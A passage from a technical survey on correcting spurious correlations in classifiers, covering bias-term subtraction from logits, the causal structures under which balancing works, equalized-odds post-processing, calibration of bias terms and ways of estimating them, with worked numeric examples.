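In logarithms, this is the model's logit minus log p(y|b) plus log p(y), the version of the correction that keeps the class frequencies. Applying it to an ideal classifier therefore gives the same function as training an ideal classifier on balanced data, so in this setting subtraction fails wherever balancing does. With real networks the results can differ, because training on balanced data may teach a network new features, while subtraction only adjusts the biased network's scores.

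### Four causal structures

Schrouff and colleagues divide the input into three parts. In a photograph of an animal, these are the animal, the background, and traits such as fur colour that depend on both the species and its surroundings. Ideally, the model would use only the animal.

They call a model risk-invariant if its expected loss stays the same when the relation between label and attribute changes. They prove that the best model for Q is invariant and optimal if two conditions hold in Q: the target features are independent of the attribute given the label, and the rest of the input adds nothing about the label once we know the target features. ("Optimal" cannot mean the lowest loss in every population, since a model that also uses the background does better on the training population. The argument does show that no other model has a lower worst-case loss.)

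The table gives their verdicts for balancing in four causal structures.

| Structure | Their example | Invariant | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Digits with a coloured strip | Yes | Yes |
| The features cause the label | Helpfulness of product reviews | Yes | No |
| A second attribute also goes with the label | Digits with a strip and a cross | No | No |
| Label and attribute jointly shape a feature | Digits whose strip colour depends on both | No | No |

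**The label causes the features.** Subtraction does everything its proponents want in this case. Someone who means to write a 7 draws the shape of a 7, and the colour of the strip has no effect on the drawing, so shape and colour are independent given the digit. Once balancing has broken the link between digit and colour, the colour carries no information about the digit, and the best model ignores it.

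**The features cause the label.** Here a review's text and its readers' habits both influence whether the readers find it helpful. As a toy example, suppose that reviews are well or badly written and concern books or gadgets, with all four combinations equally common. Book readers find 90% of the well-written reviews and 50% of the badly written ones helpful. Gadget readers are harder to please and find only 50% of the well-written reviews and 10% of the badly written ones helpful. Overall, readers find 70% of book reviews and 30% of gadget reviews helpful.

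For writing of a given quality, the odds of "helpful" are nine times as high for a book review as for a gadget review. The overall odds are 7/3 for books and 3/7 for gadgets, which differ by a factor of 5.4. The correction removes only that factor, so a well-written review still has odds of 3.9 if it is about a book and 2.3 if it is about a gadget.

This happens because quality and category, though independent among all reviews, are not conditionally independent given helpfulness. Gadget readers are harder to please, so a gadget review they found helpful is more likely to be well written (83%, compared with 64% of helpful book reviews). Balancing therefore creates a link between quality and category. In the balanced data, about 40% of book reviews and 60% of gadget reviews are well written, although the true figure is 50% for both.

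Balancing is therefore not the same as deleting the unwanted link from the causal graph, as Schrouff and colleagues prove with several examples. If books and gadgets had the same mixture of readers, 70% of well-written reviews in either category would be helpful, so the odds would be 2.3. The corrected odds for books are higher than that, so the model is not optimal. In this example the labels are still correct, and only the probabilities are wrong.

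The conclusion that balancing gives an invariant model in this case is weaker than it looks. The review task does not meet the conditions of the proof, so the conclusion rests on an experiment in which accuracy hardly changed when the association disappeared. For this structure, Schrouff and colleagues recommend leaving the data unbalanced and adding a training penalty that makes the output independent of the attribute. Using the penalty after balancing is harmful, because balancing makes the target features depend on the attribute and the penalty then removes useful information about them.

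Suppose the images have a second attribute, a green cross in one corner, and its position is correlated with both the digit and the colour of the strip. Balancing digit against colour does not generally make the cross's position independent of the digit. Subtracting log p(y|colour) also leaves information from the cross in the score, where it counts as evidence for the digit. The penalty can make things worse here, because it discourages the model from using anything related to colour and may leave it relying on the cross alone.

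Schrouff and colleagues give a small example of entangled features, in which the label y and the attribute b are independent fair coins and the only feature, x, is 1 if at least one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. The data are already balanced, so the bias term is log(1/2) for every class and subtracting it changes nothing. The best estimate of the probability that y=1 is 2/3 when x=1 and 0 when x=0. When b=1, x is always 1, so the output is 2/3. When b=0, the output averages 1/3. The output therefore still depends on the attribute, even though the attribute is independent of the label and isn't an input to the classifier.

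In some tasks, the attribute affects the label itself. *Towards Learning an Unbiased Classifier from Biased Data via Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of predicting absence from work, which pregnancy makes more common among women. An employer might want predictions that leave this effect out. The balanced distribution, in which men and women are equally common among people with the same absence record, does not describe what the women's absences would have been without pregnancy.

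### Equal label frequencies and unequal error rates

Balancing makes the label frequencies equal for both attribute values, but equalized odds concerns a classifier's errors. Under conditional independence, a classifier that uses only the target features satisfies equalized odds, because those features have the same distribution for both attribute values given the label.

Equalized odds is also a better test of whether a classifier uses the attribute than independence between output and attribute. In the toy data, a perfect classifier outputs y=1 for 90% of examples with b=1 and 10% of those with b=0, because those are the correct labels. Reimers and colleagues prove more generally, for linear data, that when the spurious relation comes from how people collected the data, the ideal classifier's output is independent of the attribute given the label, but not overall. A training penalty that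 enforces overall independence therefore moves the model away from the correct answers.

Without conditional independence, even equalized odds can be misleading. A rule that labels a review helpful exactly when it is well written doesn't use the category, but it correctly labels 64% of the helpful book reviews and 83% of the helpful gadget reviews. Its equalized-odds gap is therefore 19 points. The classifier in the earlier example with the flipping feature depended heavily on b but had no gap.

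An accuracy gap can also remain because the classes are easier to tell apart for one attribute value, for example if photographs of women are sharp and those of men are blurred. Suppose the target feature is a number with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. For b=1, its mean is 2 when y=1 and −2 when y=0. For b=0, the means are 1 and −1. With equal label frequencies, the best threshold is 0 for both attribute values, and accuracy is 98% for b=1 and 84% for b=0. Correcting for label frequencies cannot close this 14-point gap.

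Moving the threshold for b=1 doesn't close the gap either, because it raises accuracy on one label and lowers it on the other. One way to reach equalized odds is to reverse about one in seven of the answers for b=1 at random, but this makes the classifier worse for that group without helping the other. A gap that remains after subtraction therefore doesn't prove that the bias term was wrong. Zhang and colleagues' corrected models had much smaller gaps than the originals, but none of the gaps reached zero.

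*When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that support the same distinction between frequency and difficulty. They varied one group's share of the fine-tuning data from 0% to 100%, which is different from balancing labels within the group, and the effects on accuracy were very uneven. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether it had trained only on them or on none of them. A skin-lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source if its training data had included none of them. The distance between groups in the pre-trained model's internal representation predicted the effect better than a group's rarity in the earlier training data or the model's initial accuracy on it, neither of which was a consistent predictor.

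### The most accurate rule under a fairness constraint

Someone who needs a small equalized-odds gap can constrain the gap directly. In *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*, Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024) look for the classifier with the highest ordinary accuracy among those whose gap is at most a tolerance δ. They consider two classes and define the gap as the larger of the differences for the two labels, instead of their average.

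Their method starts from the most accurate unconstrained classifier and works out which of its answers to reverse. Let ŷ be the original answer for input x. Reversing it costs accuracy in proportion to

η(x) = 2p(ŷ|x) − 1,

which is 0 when the classifier is guessing and 1 when it is certain. The effect on the difference for label k is proportional to

f_k(x) = ±[ p(y=k,b=0|x)/p(y=k,b=0) − p(y=k,b=1|x)/p(y=k,b=1) ],

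with a plus sign if ŷ=1 and a minus sign if ŷ=0. Dividing f_k by η gives the bias score s_k, the change in the gap per unit of lost accuracy. The optimal rule reverses an answer when

c_0 s_0(x) + c_1 s_1(x) > 1.

A user chooses the two constants on labelled validation data and keeps the most accurate pair that meets the tolerance. Uncertain answers tend to change first because their η is small.

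The fractions in f_k also appear in Liu and colleagues' formula for the highest group-balanced accuracy. They sum the fractions over the attribute values to choose a label, whereas Chen and colleagues take the difference between them to measure how unequally an answer affects the groups.

When the input reveals b, subtraction is equivalent to using a separate threshold for each attribute value. The corrected odds exceed 1 exactly when p(y=1|x) exceeds p(y=1|b), so in the toy data the threshold is 0.9 for b=1 and 0.1 for b=0. Chen and colleagues' rule also uses two thresholds under equality of opportunity, a weaker criterion that compares accuracy only among examples with y=1. Both thresholds are 0.5 with no constraint, and they move apart as the tolerance shrinks, through pairs such as 0.64 and 0.17. *Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (2020) also finds that the best rule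 under group fairness constraints uses group-specific thresholds, sometimes with a random choice for inputs exactly at the threshold.

The two methods can therefore use the same scores but set different thresholds. Subtraction sets them from the label frequencies, without checking the resulting errors. Chen and colleagues measure those errors in a particular population and choose thresholds with the smallest loss of accuracy there. Their rule suits an organisation that must keep the gap below a set limit and expects the population to stay the same, whereas subtraction suits a setting where the link between label and attribute may change.

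Under equalized odds, tightening the tolerance can restore some original answers as well as reverse others. In a synthetic example, Chen and colleagues found that some answers reversed at a tolerance of 0.15 went back to the original at 0.01. Therefore, no single number can rank individual answers by how unfair they are under this criterion.

The rule can be applied to new inputs whose attribute isn't recorded, but it needs a model that predicts the label and attribute together. It works only for two classes and produces a label instead of a corrected probability. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) derives optimal rules of this kind for more general classification problems, using a model that predicts group membership from the input.

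### Several attributes at once

A model may rely on more than one spurious attribute. Zhang and colleagues train a patch model for each attribute and subtract both terms from the logits. Like Han and colleagues' sum of bias models, this is correct if the attributes are independent given the label and the classes are equally common.

If the second attribute, b2, is a copy of the first, b1, subtracting a bias term for each counts the same evidence twice. In the toy data, when b1=1, this divides the model's odds by 81 instead of 9, so target evidence of 3 to 1 for y=1 ends up as odds of 1 to 3. When b1=0, evidence of 3 to 1 against y=1 ends up as odds of 3 to 1 in its favour. With evidence of this strength, the doubly corrected classifier always predicts the label opposite to the attribute, so it is right on 10% of the training data, while predicting from the attribute alone is right on 90%.

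The bias has therefore reversed. Partial overlap has the same effect, but milder. If b2 matches b1 in 90% of examples regardless of the label, as a hairstyle might match gender, then b2=1 alone gives odds of about 4.6. Subtracting both terms divides the odds by 41, when the correct factor is still 9.

Two attributes can also predict the label only when taken together. Suppose y=1 in 90% of examples where b1 and b2 differ and in 10% where they match, with all four attribute combinations equally common. Neither attribute predicts y alone, so both bias terms are constant and subtracting them has no effect.

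| Relation between the attributes | Correct factor | Factor removed by two subtractions |
|---|---|---|
| Independent given the label, each with odds of 9 | 81 | 81 |
| b2 matches b1 in 90% of examples | 9 | 41 |
| b2 is a copy of b1 | 9 | 81 |
| Informative only in combination | 9 | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues tested the double subtraction on UrbanCars, a set of composite images of cars, where it greatly reduced the gaps for both background and accompanying object. According to *Inference Dynamics* (2026), the accompanying object independently matches the type of car with probability 0.95. If the background matches equally often, each attribute contributes odds of 19 and the pair contributes 361, as adding the two terms assumes. The test therefore provides little evidence about attributes that overlap, such as age and grey hair.

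The general solution is to treat each combination of attribute values as a single attribute and subtract log p(y|b1,b2) once. This requires enough examples of every combination. If two attributes each agree with the label 95% of the time, independently of each other, both disagree with it in only one example in 400. Ten binary attributes and two labels make 2,048 groups, many of which will be empty in any realistic dataset.

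Chen and colleagues avoid the double counting in another way. Their rule adds a bias score for each constraint, so equalized odds for two attributes requires four scores and four constants. The user fits all the constants together and measures the gaps that remain under the combined rule, so overlapping attributes do not automatically cause a double correction. This requires a search over four constants instead of two, and the validation data must include enough examples of every group in the constraints.

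## Calibration and the scale of the logits

The correction subtracts one set of log-odds from another, and the result is meaningful only if both correspond to true probabilities. A model that outputs 0.97 where the true frequency is 0.9 picks the right label and is only slightly off in probability, but the log-odds used in the subtraction are 3.48 instead of 2.20.

### An overconfident bias term

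Suppose the classifier for the toy data is perfect and the target evidence always has odds of 3 or 1/3 for y=1. For an input with b=1 and target odds of 3, the classifier's odds are 27. Subtracting the true bias term, log 9 ≈ 2.20, brings the odds back to 3. If the bias-only model outputs 0.97 instead of 0.9, the subtraction removes 3.48, which divides the odds by 32. The corrected odds are then 0.84, so the predicted label becomes y=0, although the attribute and the target evidence both favour y=1.

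Inputs with b=1 and target odds of 1/3 also get the label y=0. If the bias-only model is equally overconfident for b=0, with 0.03 in place of 0.1, every input with b=0 gets the label y=1, and group-balanced accuracy falls from 75% to 50%, which is chance. Real evidence varies in strength, so an error of this size would mislabel only the inputs with weak evidence.

To state the rule in general, let t be the target evidence in log-odds, β the attribute's true contribution and β̂ the amount subtracted. The corrected log-odds are

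t + (β − β̂).

The error β − β̂ outweighs the target evidence when it has the opposite sign and a larger magnitude. In the example, the error is −1.28 and the evidence is 1.10.

A bias term can also be underconfident. If the bias-only model outputs 0.75 instead of 0.9, the subtraction removes 1.10 from the logit and leaves 1.10 of bias. An input with b=1 and target odds of 1/3 then gets even odds, and the remaining bias outweighs any weaker evidence against the attribute. So an overconfident bias term harms predictions on inputs whose attribute and target evidence agree, which are the majority in the training data, and an underconfident one harms predictions on inputs where they disagree.

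The same error in probability shifts the log-odds more near 0 and 1. Moving from 0.50 to 0.57 shifts them by 0.28, while moving from 0.90 to 0.97 shifts them by 1.28. Even the much smaller move from 0.99 to 0.999 shifts them by 2.31. The bias term therefore has to be most accurate where the spurious correlation is strongest. About 2% of the men in CelebA are blond, and a bias-only model that estimated 1% would double the corrected odds of "blond" for every man.

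### An overconfident classifier

The classifier's own logits can be on the wrong scale too. If they are c times too large, its log-odds are c(t + β), and subtracting the true bias term gives

c(t + β) − β = ct + (c − 1)β.

If an overconfident classifier multiplies the correct log-odds by c, subtracting the bias leaves (c − 1) times the bias in the score. For example, if c=2, b=1 and the target odds are 1/3, the target evidence contributes −1.10 and the attribute contributes 2.20. The correct log-odds are therefore 1.10, but the classifier outputs 2.20. Subtracting the attribute's 2.20 gives 0, a tie, although the target evidence alone favors y=0 by 3 to 1.

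The table shows how the scale changes the decision for inputs with b=1. The middle column compares the attribute's remaining effect with the target evidence, which is also c times too large.

| Factor c | Attribute's effect remaining | Target odds above which the label is y=1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | −100% (reversed) | 9 |
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 1/3 |
| 4 | 75% | about 1/5 |
| No subtraction | 100% | 1/9 |

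Guo and colleagues found that modern networks tend to be overconfident, which suggests that plain subtraction will usually correct too little. As c grows, the corrected classifier approaches the uncorrected one.

Menon and colleagues' tunable factor, which multiplies the subtracted term, can compensate for this. Setting it to c leaves ct, which has the right sign, although the probabilities are still too extreme.

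By the same algebra, two errors can cancel. If the logits of the classifier and the bias-only model are both twice as large as they should be, their difference is 2t and every label is right. Calibrating only the bias-only model would then bring back half of the attribute's effect. A bias term distilled from the classifier's own outputs, as in Zhang and colleagues' method, may share the classifier's scale.

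### When calibration error changes decisions

*Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) proves two theorems about the bias-only model in methods that use its output to adjust the main model's training. The paper assumes that training finds the best possible main model, which makes the result the same as subtraction from a perfectly calibrated classifier. Both theorems are for two equally common classes, and the first also assumes conditional independence.

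The first theorem concerns all inputs to which the bias-only model assigns the same probability for a given class. The model's calibration error on this set is the difference between that probability and the actual share of these inputs that belong to the class. Debiasing performance is the share of inputs on which the corrected model picks the label best supported by the target features alone. According to the theorem, debiasing performance declines as the calibration error grows beyond a threshold.

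The threshold depends on how much the true probabilities given the attribute features vary within the set, since a bias-only model that groups different inputs together can't be right about all of them. It also depends on the certainty of the target features, defined as the lowest probability they ever give to the class they favour. The more certain they are, the larger the error needed to overturn them. Xiong and colleagues suggest this as one reason calibration helped less consistently in their image experiments than in their language experiments, since people disagree less about whether a picture shows an elephant than about whether one sentence follows from another.

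In the toy data, the certainty is 0.75. When b=1, any bias-only probability between 0.75 and about 0.964 gives every input the label that its target features favour. A lower probability mislabels the 30% of these inputs whose target features favour y=0, and a higher one mislabels the 70% whose target features favour y=1.

The size of the error in probability is therefore, by itself, a poor guide to its effect. An output of 0.80 is off by 0.10 and does no harm, while an output of 0.97 is off by only 0.07 and changes most of the labels. The proof treats overestimates and underestimates separately, and the theorem is best read as a statement about what happens when an error grows in one direction.

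The second theorem compares the corrected model with the ideal predictor, meaning the most accurate one for the training population. Their labels for an input differ exactly when the bias-only model gives the ideal predictor's label a higher probability than the ideal predictor does. When b=1, for example, the bias-only model gives y=1 a probability of 0.9, so the correction changes the label if the ideal predictor gives y=1 a probability of 0.75 but not if it gives 0.964. The theorem holds even if the bias-only model is badly wrong.

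Each disagreement lowers ordinary accuracy, and making the bias-only model less confident can only reduce the number of disagreements. Calibrating an overconfident bias-only model can therefore improve both debiasing and ordinary accuracy. Calibrating an underconfident one raises its confidence, so any gain in debiasing may come with a loss of ordinary accuracy.

### Temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration

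Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits by one number T before the softmax, with T chosen to minimise the log-loss. A classifier whose logits are twice too large needs T=2. A bias-only model that outputs 0.97 and 0.03 instead of 0.9 and 0.1 needs T=1.58, which reduces its log-odds from 3.48 to 2.20. Dividing by T never changes which class has the highest probability, so the model's own accuracy stays the same. It can still change the label predicted after subtraction, as the examples above show.

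Subtraction after training requires fitting T on examples that the classifier did not train on. A large network can be right and extremely confident on all its training examples, so a temperature fitted to those would not reveal overconfidence. The examples should also come from the training population, because the correction starts from p(y|x) in that population.

One temperature can't repair errors that differ between classes. Suppose a bias-only model outputs 0.97 when b=1, where 0.9 is right, but correctly outputs 0.1 when b=0. The first output needs T=1.58 and the second needs T=1. Dirichlet calibration is more flexible. It takes the logarithms of the model's class probabilities, multiplies them by a matrix, adds an intercept for each class and applies the softmax again:

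calibrated p = softmax(W log p + a).

In this example it can multiply the log-odds by 0.77 and subtract 0.49, which makes both outputs right. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the predicted class. It also has more parameters, so Xiong and colleagues penalise the intercepts and the off-diagonal entries of the matrix to prevent overfitting.

In tests on four bias-only models for language tasks, Dirichlet calibration reduced the calibration error by more than half in every case, while temperature scaling reduced it by 12% to 59%. Neither method is necessary when the attribute is a recorded value with plenty of examples, because the observed label frequencies are then calibrated except for sampling error.

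### Terms that training outgrows

Using a temperature assumes that the scale of the logits is fixed, but the scale can keep growing during training. Once a linear classifier labels every training example correctly, scaling up all its weights reduces the log-loss further, so gradient descent keeps doing this indefinitely. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (Kini, Oymak and colleagues, 2021) analyzes how this growth affects corrections built into the training loss.

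They write the labels as y=+1 and y=−1 and the classifier's score as f(x), and they study the loss

ω_y log[1 + exp(ι_y − Δ_y y f(x))].

The weight ω_y makes some classes count for more. The additive term ι_y shifts the log-odds, as the training form of the bias correction does, and Δ_y multiplies the score. The theorem applies to linear classifiers on linearly separable data. As the limit on the size of the classifier's weights increases, the direction of the best weights, and hence the boundary between the classes, comes to depend only on the ratio of the two Δ's, and not on ω or ι.

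An additive term is fixed, so it has less influence as the scores grow. A shift of 2.2 can change the predicted class of an example with log-odds of 2, but not of one with log-odds of 200. A multiplicative term grows with the scores. As they grow, the classifier approaches a support vector machine, the separating rule with the smallest weights that gives every training example a required margin. The multiplicative terms set a larger required margin for the rare class, which moves the boundary toward the common class.

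The theorem is mainly about rare classes, but a more general version in the same paper lets the additive term vary between examples. That version covers a bias term log p(y|b) added to the logits during training, provided every label has nonzero probability at every attribute value. For a linear model on separable data, this form of the correction eventually has no effect, though the effect fades slowly because the weights grow only with the logarithm of training time.

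Kini and colleagues illustrated this with synthetic data. They drew 100 training examples from two Gaussian clouds in 300 dimensions, with a tenth of the examples in the rare class, and trained linear classifiers on between 5 and 300 of the coordinates. With about 45 or more coordinates, the classifiers made no training errors. The additive versions then had the same balanced error (the average of the error rates for the two classes) as an ordinary support vector machine, and the multiplicative version had a lower balanced error. The multiplicative version made far fewer errors on the rare class but more on the common class, so its overall error was higher. With fewer coordinates, when the classes could not be separated perfectly, additive terms based on class frequencies helped.

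The multiplicative terms have the drawback of favouring the common class in the first steps of training. While all scores are near zero, Δ_y acts like a weight on the example, and the rare class has the smaller Δ. In another experiment, with 30 examples in 50 dimensions, an additive term offset this and made training much faster. Additive terms could also give the lower balanced error if training stopped early enough, or if a penalty kept the weights small. The theorem therefore applies to very long training without such a penalty, and many practical networks aren't trained that way.

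The difference also appeared in a deep network trained on Waterbirds, a set of pictures whose background, land or water, usually matches the kind of bird. After 300 passes through the data, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% with the ordinary loss, 70.1% with additive terms and 75.4% with multiplicative ones, with standard deviations of about two points. This is only a rough test of the bias correction, because the additive terms came from a rule of thumb based on group size and were not logarithms of frequencies.

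### Subtracting after training has finished

The theorem doesn't apply when a term is subtracted from the logits of a classifier that has already been trained. Growing logits still cause problems in that case because they increase c, but rescaling the logits or enlarging the subtracted term to match them is a simple fix.

Kini and colleagues prove that, for two classes, their multiplicative loss leads to exactly the same classifier as training an ordinary support vector machine and then moving its threshold. If the rare class needs a margin δ times that of the common class, the threshold moves by (δ − 1)/(δ + 1), in units where the closest training examples have scores of 1 and −1. With δ = 3, it moves by 0.5. The result doesn't extend to margins that depend on the attribute as well as the class.

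Mor and Carmon (2025) later analyzed the best size for the adjustment in *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance*. They model the data as Gaussian clouds, one for each class, in a very high dimension with a fixed number of training examples. They derive approximate formulas for the test error of linear classifiers trained until the loss reaches zero.

In this model, ordinary training fails on rare classes because noise from the many examples of common classes dominates the rare classes' weights. If the classifier also learns an intercept for each class, the error on the worst class tends to 100% as the dimension grows. Kini and colleagues' theorem implies that adding a class-frequency term to the loss eventually leads to the same classifier as ordinary training. Subtracting a well-chosen term from the logits after training works, and when all classes are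 equally easy to detect, it does at least as well as a well-tuned multiplicative loss.

When the classifier has learned intercepts, the best term to subtract is proportional to the class size in the high-dimensional limit, rather than equal to the logarithm of the class frequency. Mor and Carmon's formulas suggest that this is because the learned intercepts also grow in proportion to class size, and the best subtraction roughly cancels them.

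If two classes have 500 and 5 examples, these formulas give intercepts that differ by about 0.98, on a scale where every training example has a margin of 1. The log-frequencies differ by 4.6, and subtracting them from logits on this scale would assign nearly every new input to the rare class. Subtracting log-frequencies is correct when the logits are log-probabilities, as the Bayesian derivations assume, but a classifier trained to zero loss no longer produces log-probabilities.

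Simulations in 100,000 dimensions matched the formulas closely. The predicted term also worked well for a kernel classifier, a nonlinear method with fixed features, on an imbalanced set of small photographs. For a fine-tuned neural network, it did slightly better than the logarithm with ten classes and worse on two sets with fewer classes. Mor and Carmon note that these networks did not train for very long, whereas the theory describes the limit of infinite training. The logarithm is therefore a reasonable starting point for a real network, but its multiplier needs tuning on held-out data.

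They also correct a detail in the earlier work. Multiplicative losses come in two easily confused forms. The first, which Kini and colleagues analysed for two classes, scales the whole difference between two logits by a factor that depends on the true class. The second scales each class's logit by its own factor. With two classes, the second form has no effect on the final boundary, and with three or more it can fail badly where the first succeeds.

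All of this concerns rare classes, and Mor and Carmon warn that spurious correlations are a harder problem. They cite a proof that, in a similar Gaussian model with a spurious feature, no method that fits every training example can generalise well, and they find no such barrier for rare classes. The proof does not rule out subtraction, because subtraction can undo the perfect fit to the training examples, but success with rare classes is weak evidence that it will work for a spuriously correlated attribute.

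### Calibration for each attribute value

A classifier that is calibrated on the whole population may still be miscalibrated for one attribute value. Suppose it outputs 0.75 for y=1 on a set of inputs, half with b=1 and half with b=0, and the true frequencies of y=1 are 0.95 and 0.55 respectively. The average is 0.75, so a calibration test on the whole set finds no error. Suppose also that, for b=1, subtracting the bias divides the odds of y=1 by 9. The classifier's odds fall from 3 to 1/3, so it predicts y=0. The true odds are 19, so the corrected odds should be about 2.1 and the prediction should be y=1. When the attribute is visible in the input, the correction needs probabilities that are calibrated separately for each attribute value.

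Calibration within subgroups is called multicalibration. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, argue that companies have made little use of it because existing methods require subgroups to be specified by hand, do not scale, or may worsen other measures such as log-loss. A method that needs a list of subgroups can also miss those that nobody listed, so *Clustered Calibration* (2025) looks for subpopulations that the model has learned implicitly. For a known spurious attribute, the list is short, but subtraction still requires enough held-out examples of each value.

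An overall calibration error can hide a large error in a small subgroup. If 2% of the data have an error of 30 percentage points, they add only 0.6 points to the average. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) therefore computes the error within each subgroup, relative to the subgroup's size, and reports the largest error.

*Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) examines a different kind of calibration, for classifiers that output a set of possible labels instead of a single one. This calibration sets a threshold on the scores so that the set contains the true label 90% of the time. In one test on Waterbirds, with a single threshold for all images, the sets contained the true label for 89% of images overall, but only 51% of images of waterbirds on land.

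They then set a separate threshold for each combination of label and background. They test each candidate label for a new image against the threshold of the group the image would belong to if that label were correct, so the method doesn't need the true label. This raised worst-group coverage from 51% to 85% without changing the model. Across five ways of training the classifier's last layer, worst-group coverage varied by up to 36 points with a shared threshold and by at most 2.4 points with separate ones.

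Like subtraction, the method leaves the model unchanged and treats the same score differently depending on label and attribute. But Octadion and colleagues measure the adjustment from scores on held-out data, whereas subtraction infers it from label frequencies. They did not test subtraction, and separate thresholds reach the target in each group almost by design. The 51% is still a strong reason to check the scale of the scores in each group before relying on one temperature for all of them.

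In the same test, separate thresholds raised the average number of labels per set from 0.98 to 1.21, so the classifier gave a single answer less often. They also require knowing the attribute of each new image. When a second model predicted the attribute from the image features, worst-group coverage stayed within two points of the original result in 30 of 34 comparisons.

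## How the bias term is estimated

The correction needs a value of log p(y|b) for every input, which can be estimated in several ways. One is to count labels for each value of the attribute, which requires the training data and a record of each input's attribute. Anyone who can only query the trained model has to infer the term from its outputs instead. The two estimates can differ because the model's reliance on the attribute may not match the label frequencies.

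### Counting labels

Counting means grouping the training examples by attribute value and taking the share of each label within each group. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds over water in the Waterbirds dataset, and 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds over land. The odds of "waterbird" are 5.7 to 1 over water and 1 to 62 over land, which gives bias terms of 1.75 and −4.13 in log-odds. The term for land is larger in magnitude partly because landbirds are more common overall.

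The precision of the estimate depends mainly on the smallest group. The standard error of log-odds computed from two counts is roughly the square root of the sum of their reciprocals, so for 56 waterbirds and 3,498 landbirds over land it is 0.13, or about 14% in the odds. A sample a tenth as large would contain five or six waterbirds over land, and the standard error would be 0.43, or a factor of 1.5 in the odds. If the sample contained none, the term would be the logarithm of zero. Adding a small constant to every count avoids this, but the constant then determines the result. With 0 waterbirds and 350 landbirds, adding 1 to each count gives odds of 1 to 351, and adding 0.5 gives 1 to 701.

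### Models restricted to hand-picked features

When the attribute is not recorded, a bias-only model can estimate p(y|b) from features chosen in advance. Clark and colleagues chose features whose relation to the label they expected to change in new data, and trained a simple classifier on those features alone. For questions about pictures, the classifier's only input was the question type, one of 65 categories based on the first few words.

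For the sentence pairs of MNLI, the bias-only model was a linear classifier with five measures of word overlap: whether the second sentence is a subsequence of the first, whether all its words appear in the first, what share of them do, and the average and maximum word-vector distance between words in the two sentences. In one reading-comprehension task, the bias-only model chose the sentence that shared the most distinctive words with the question.

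To keep class frequencies out of the overlap classifier's bias term, Clark and colleagues weighted the data so that pairs where the second sentence follows from the first counted as much in total as all other pairs. They also made the classifier give equal probability to "neutral" and "contradiction", so that it could learn only whether overlap suggests that one sentence follows from the other. For the picture questions, some answers never occurred with a given question type and so had zero probability. They added a learned constant to the probabilities to keep the logarithm finite.

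Such a model can represent uncertainty about the attribute, which a table of counts cannot. Someone still has to know what the shortcut is and write features that capture it.

### A deliberately biased network

The attribute is often unlabelled. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) describes a common approach, which is to assume that an ordinarily trained model is biased and use what it has learned for debiasing. Liu and colleagues train one network to be as biased as possible and use its predictions to correct a second network as it trains.

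One way to estimate the bias term is to train a biased network with the generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability of the correct label and q is a constant between 0 and 1. Its gradient equals that of the ordinary log-loss multiplied by p^q. With q = 0.7, the usual choice, an example with p = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.93 and one with p = 0.1 gets 0.20. Training therefore concentrates on examples that the network already classifies well, and early in training these are mostly the ones where the shortcut gives the correct label.

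In the one-to-one case, each class goes with its own attribute value, such as each digit with its own colour. The biased network's probability for class j then serves as the probability of attribute value j. If most 3s are green and the network gives a green 7 a 90% probability of being a 3, Liu and colleagues read this as a 90% probability that the digit is green. Since the true labels are known, they can estimate the frequency of each group:

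P(y,a) ≈ (1/N) Σ P(a|x_i), summed over the examples i with label y.

For each example, the method takes the most probable attribute value and adds the logarithms of the matching group frequencies to the second network's logits. It updates the frequencies with a running average over small batches. Updating them only after each full pass through the data worked much worse, possibly because the biased network's predictions change quickly early in training.

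In the toy data, the true odds of y=1 given b=1 are 9. If the biased network always gives the correct attribute value a probability of 0.95, the estimated frequencies are 0.43 for y=1 with b=1 and 0.07 for y=0 with b=1. The estimated odds are then only 6.1, so uncertainty about the attribute weakens the correction. Now suppose the network always gives one attribute value a probability of 1, but has learned the true label instead of the attribute for half of the examples where the two disagree. It assigns those examples to the wrong attribute value, which raises the estimated odds to 19 and makes the correction too strong.

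In the many-to-one case, several classes share an attribute value. If 0s and 1s are both brown, the probability of brown is the sum of the network's probabilities for 0 and 1. In the one-to-many case, a class can have several attribute values. If 0s may be red or dark green, the probability for 0 must be divided between the two colours. Liu and colleagues divide it using pseudo-labels for the attribute and weights from an earlier method. Both cases require knowing which classes go with which attribute values, but finding this out is much less work than labelling every example.

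Using the one-to-one rule where it was wrong changed accuracy by less than one point in all eight comparisons on coloured digits. But only one or two of the ten digits in those tests departed from the one-to-one pattern, so using the wrong rule could do little harm.

The assumption that classes and attribute values match one-to-one also fits CelebA poorly. It pairs "blond" with women and "not blond" with men, but 76% of the women are not blond. A network that used only gender would predict "not blond" for everyone, and the method would then label every face as a man's. Liu and colleagues' method still greatly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, so it can help even when it infers the attribute inaccurately.

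### Project-Probe-Aggregate

Zhu and colleagues address this problem by removing class frequencies from the biased model, and they also make it harder for that model to use the right features. They start with CLIP, a pair of networks that represent images and captions as comparable vectors. They keep CLIP fixed and train only linear classifiers on its image vectors, in three steps.

1. **Project.** CLIP's text network converts each class name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a waterbird", into a vector. The method removes the part of every image vector that lies along these class vectors and trains a biased classifier on what remains. The training loss includes a class-frequency term, so the classifier does not simply favour common classes.
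2. **Probe.** Each training example gets a pseudo-attribute, which records whether the biased classifier got it wrong. Label and pseudo-attribute together define a pseudo-group. A new classifier learns to predict the pseudo-group, with the logarithm of each group's frequency added to its logits during training.
3. **Aggregate.** For each class, the method adds up the weights of its groups. This produces an ordinary linear classifier that needs no correction at test time.

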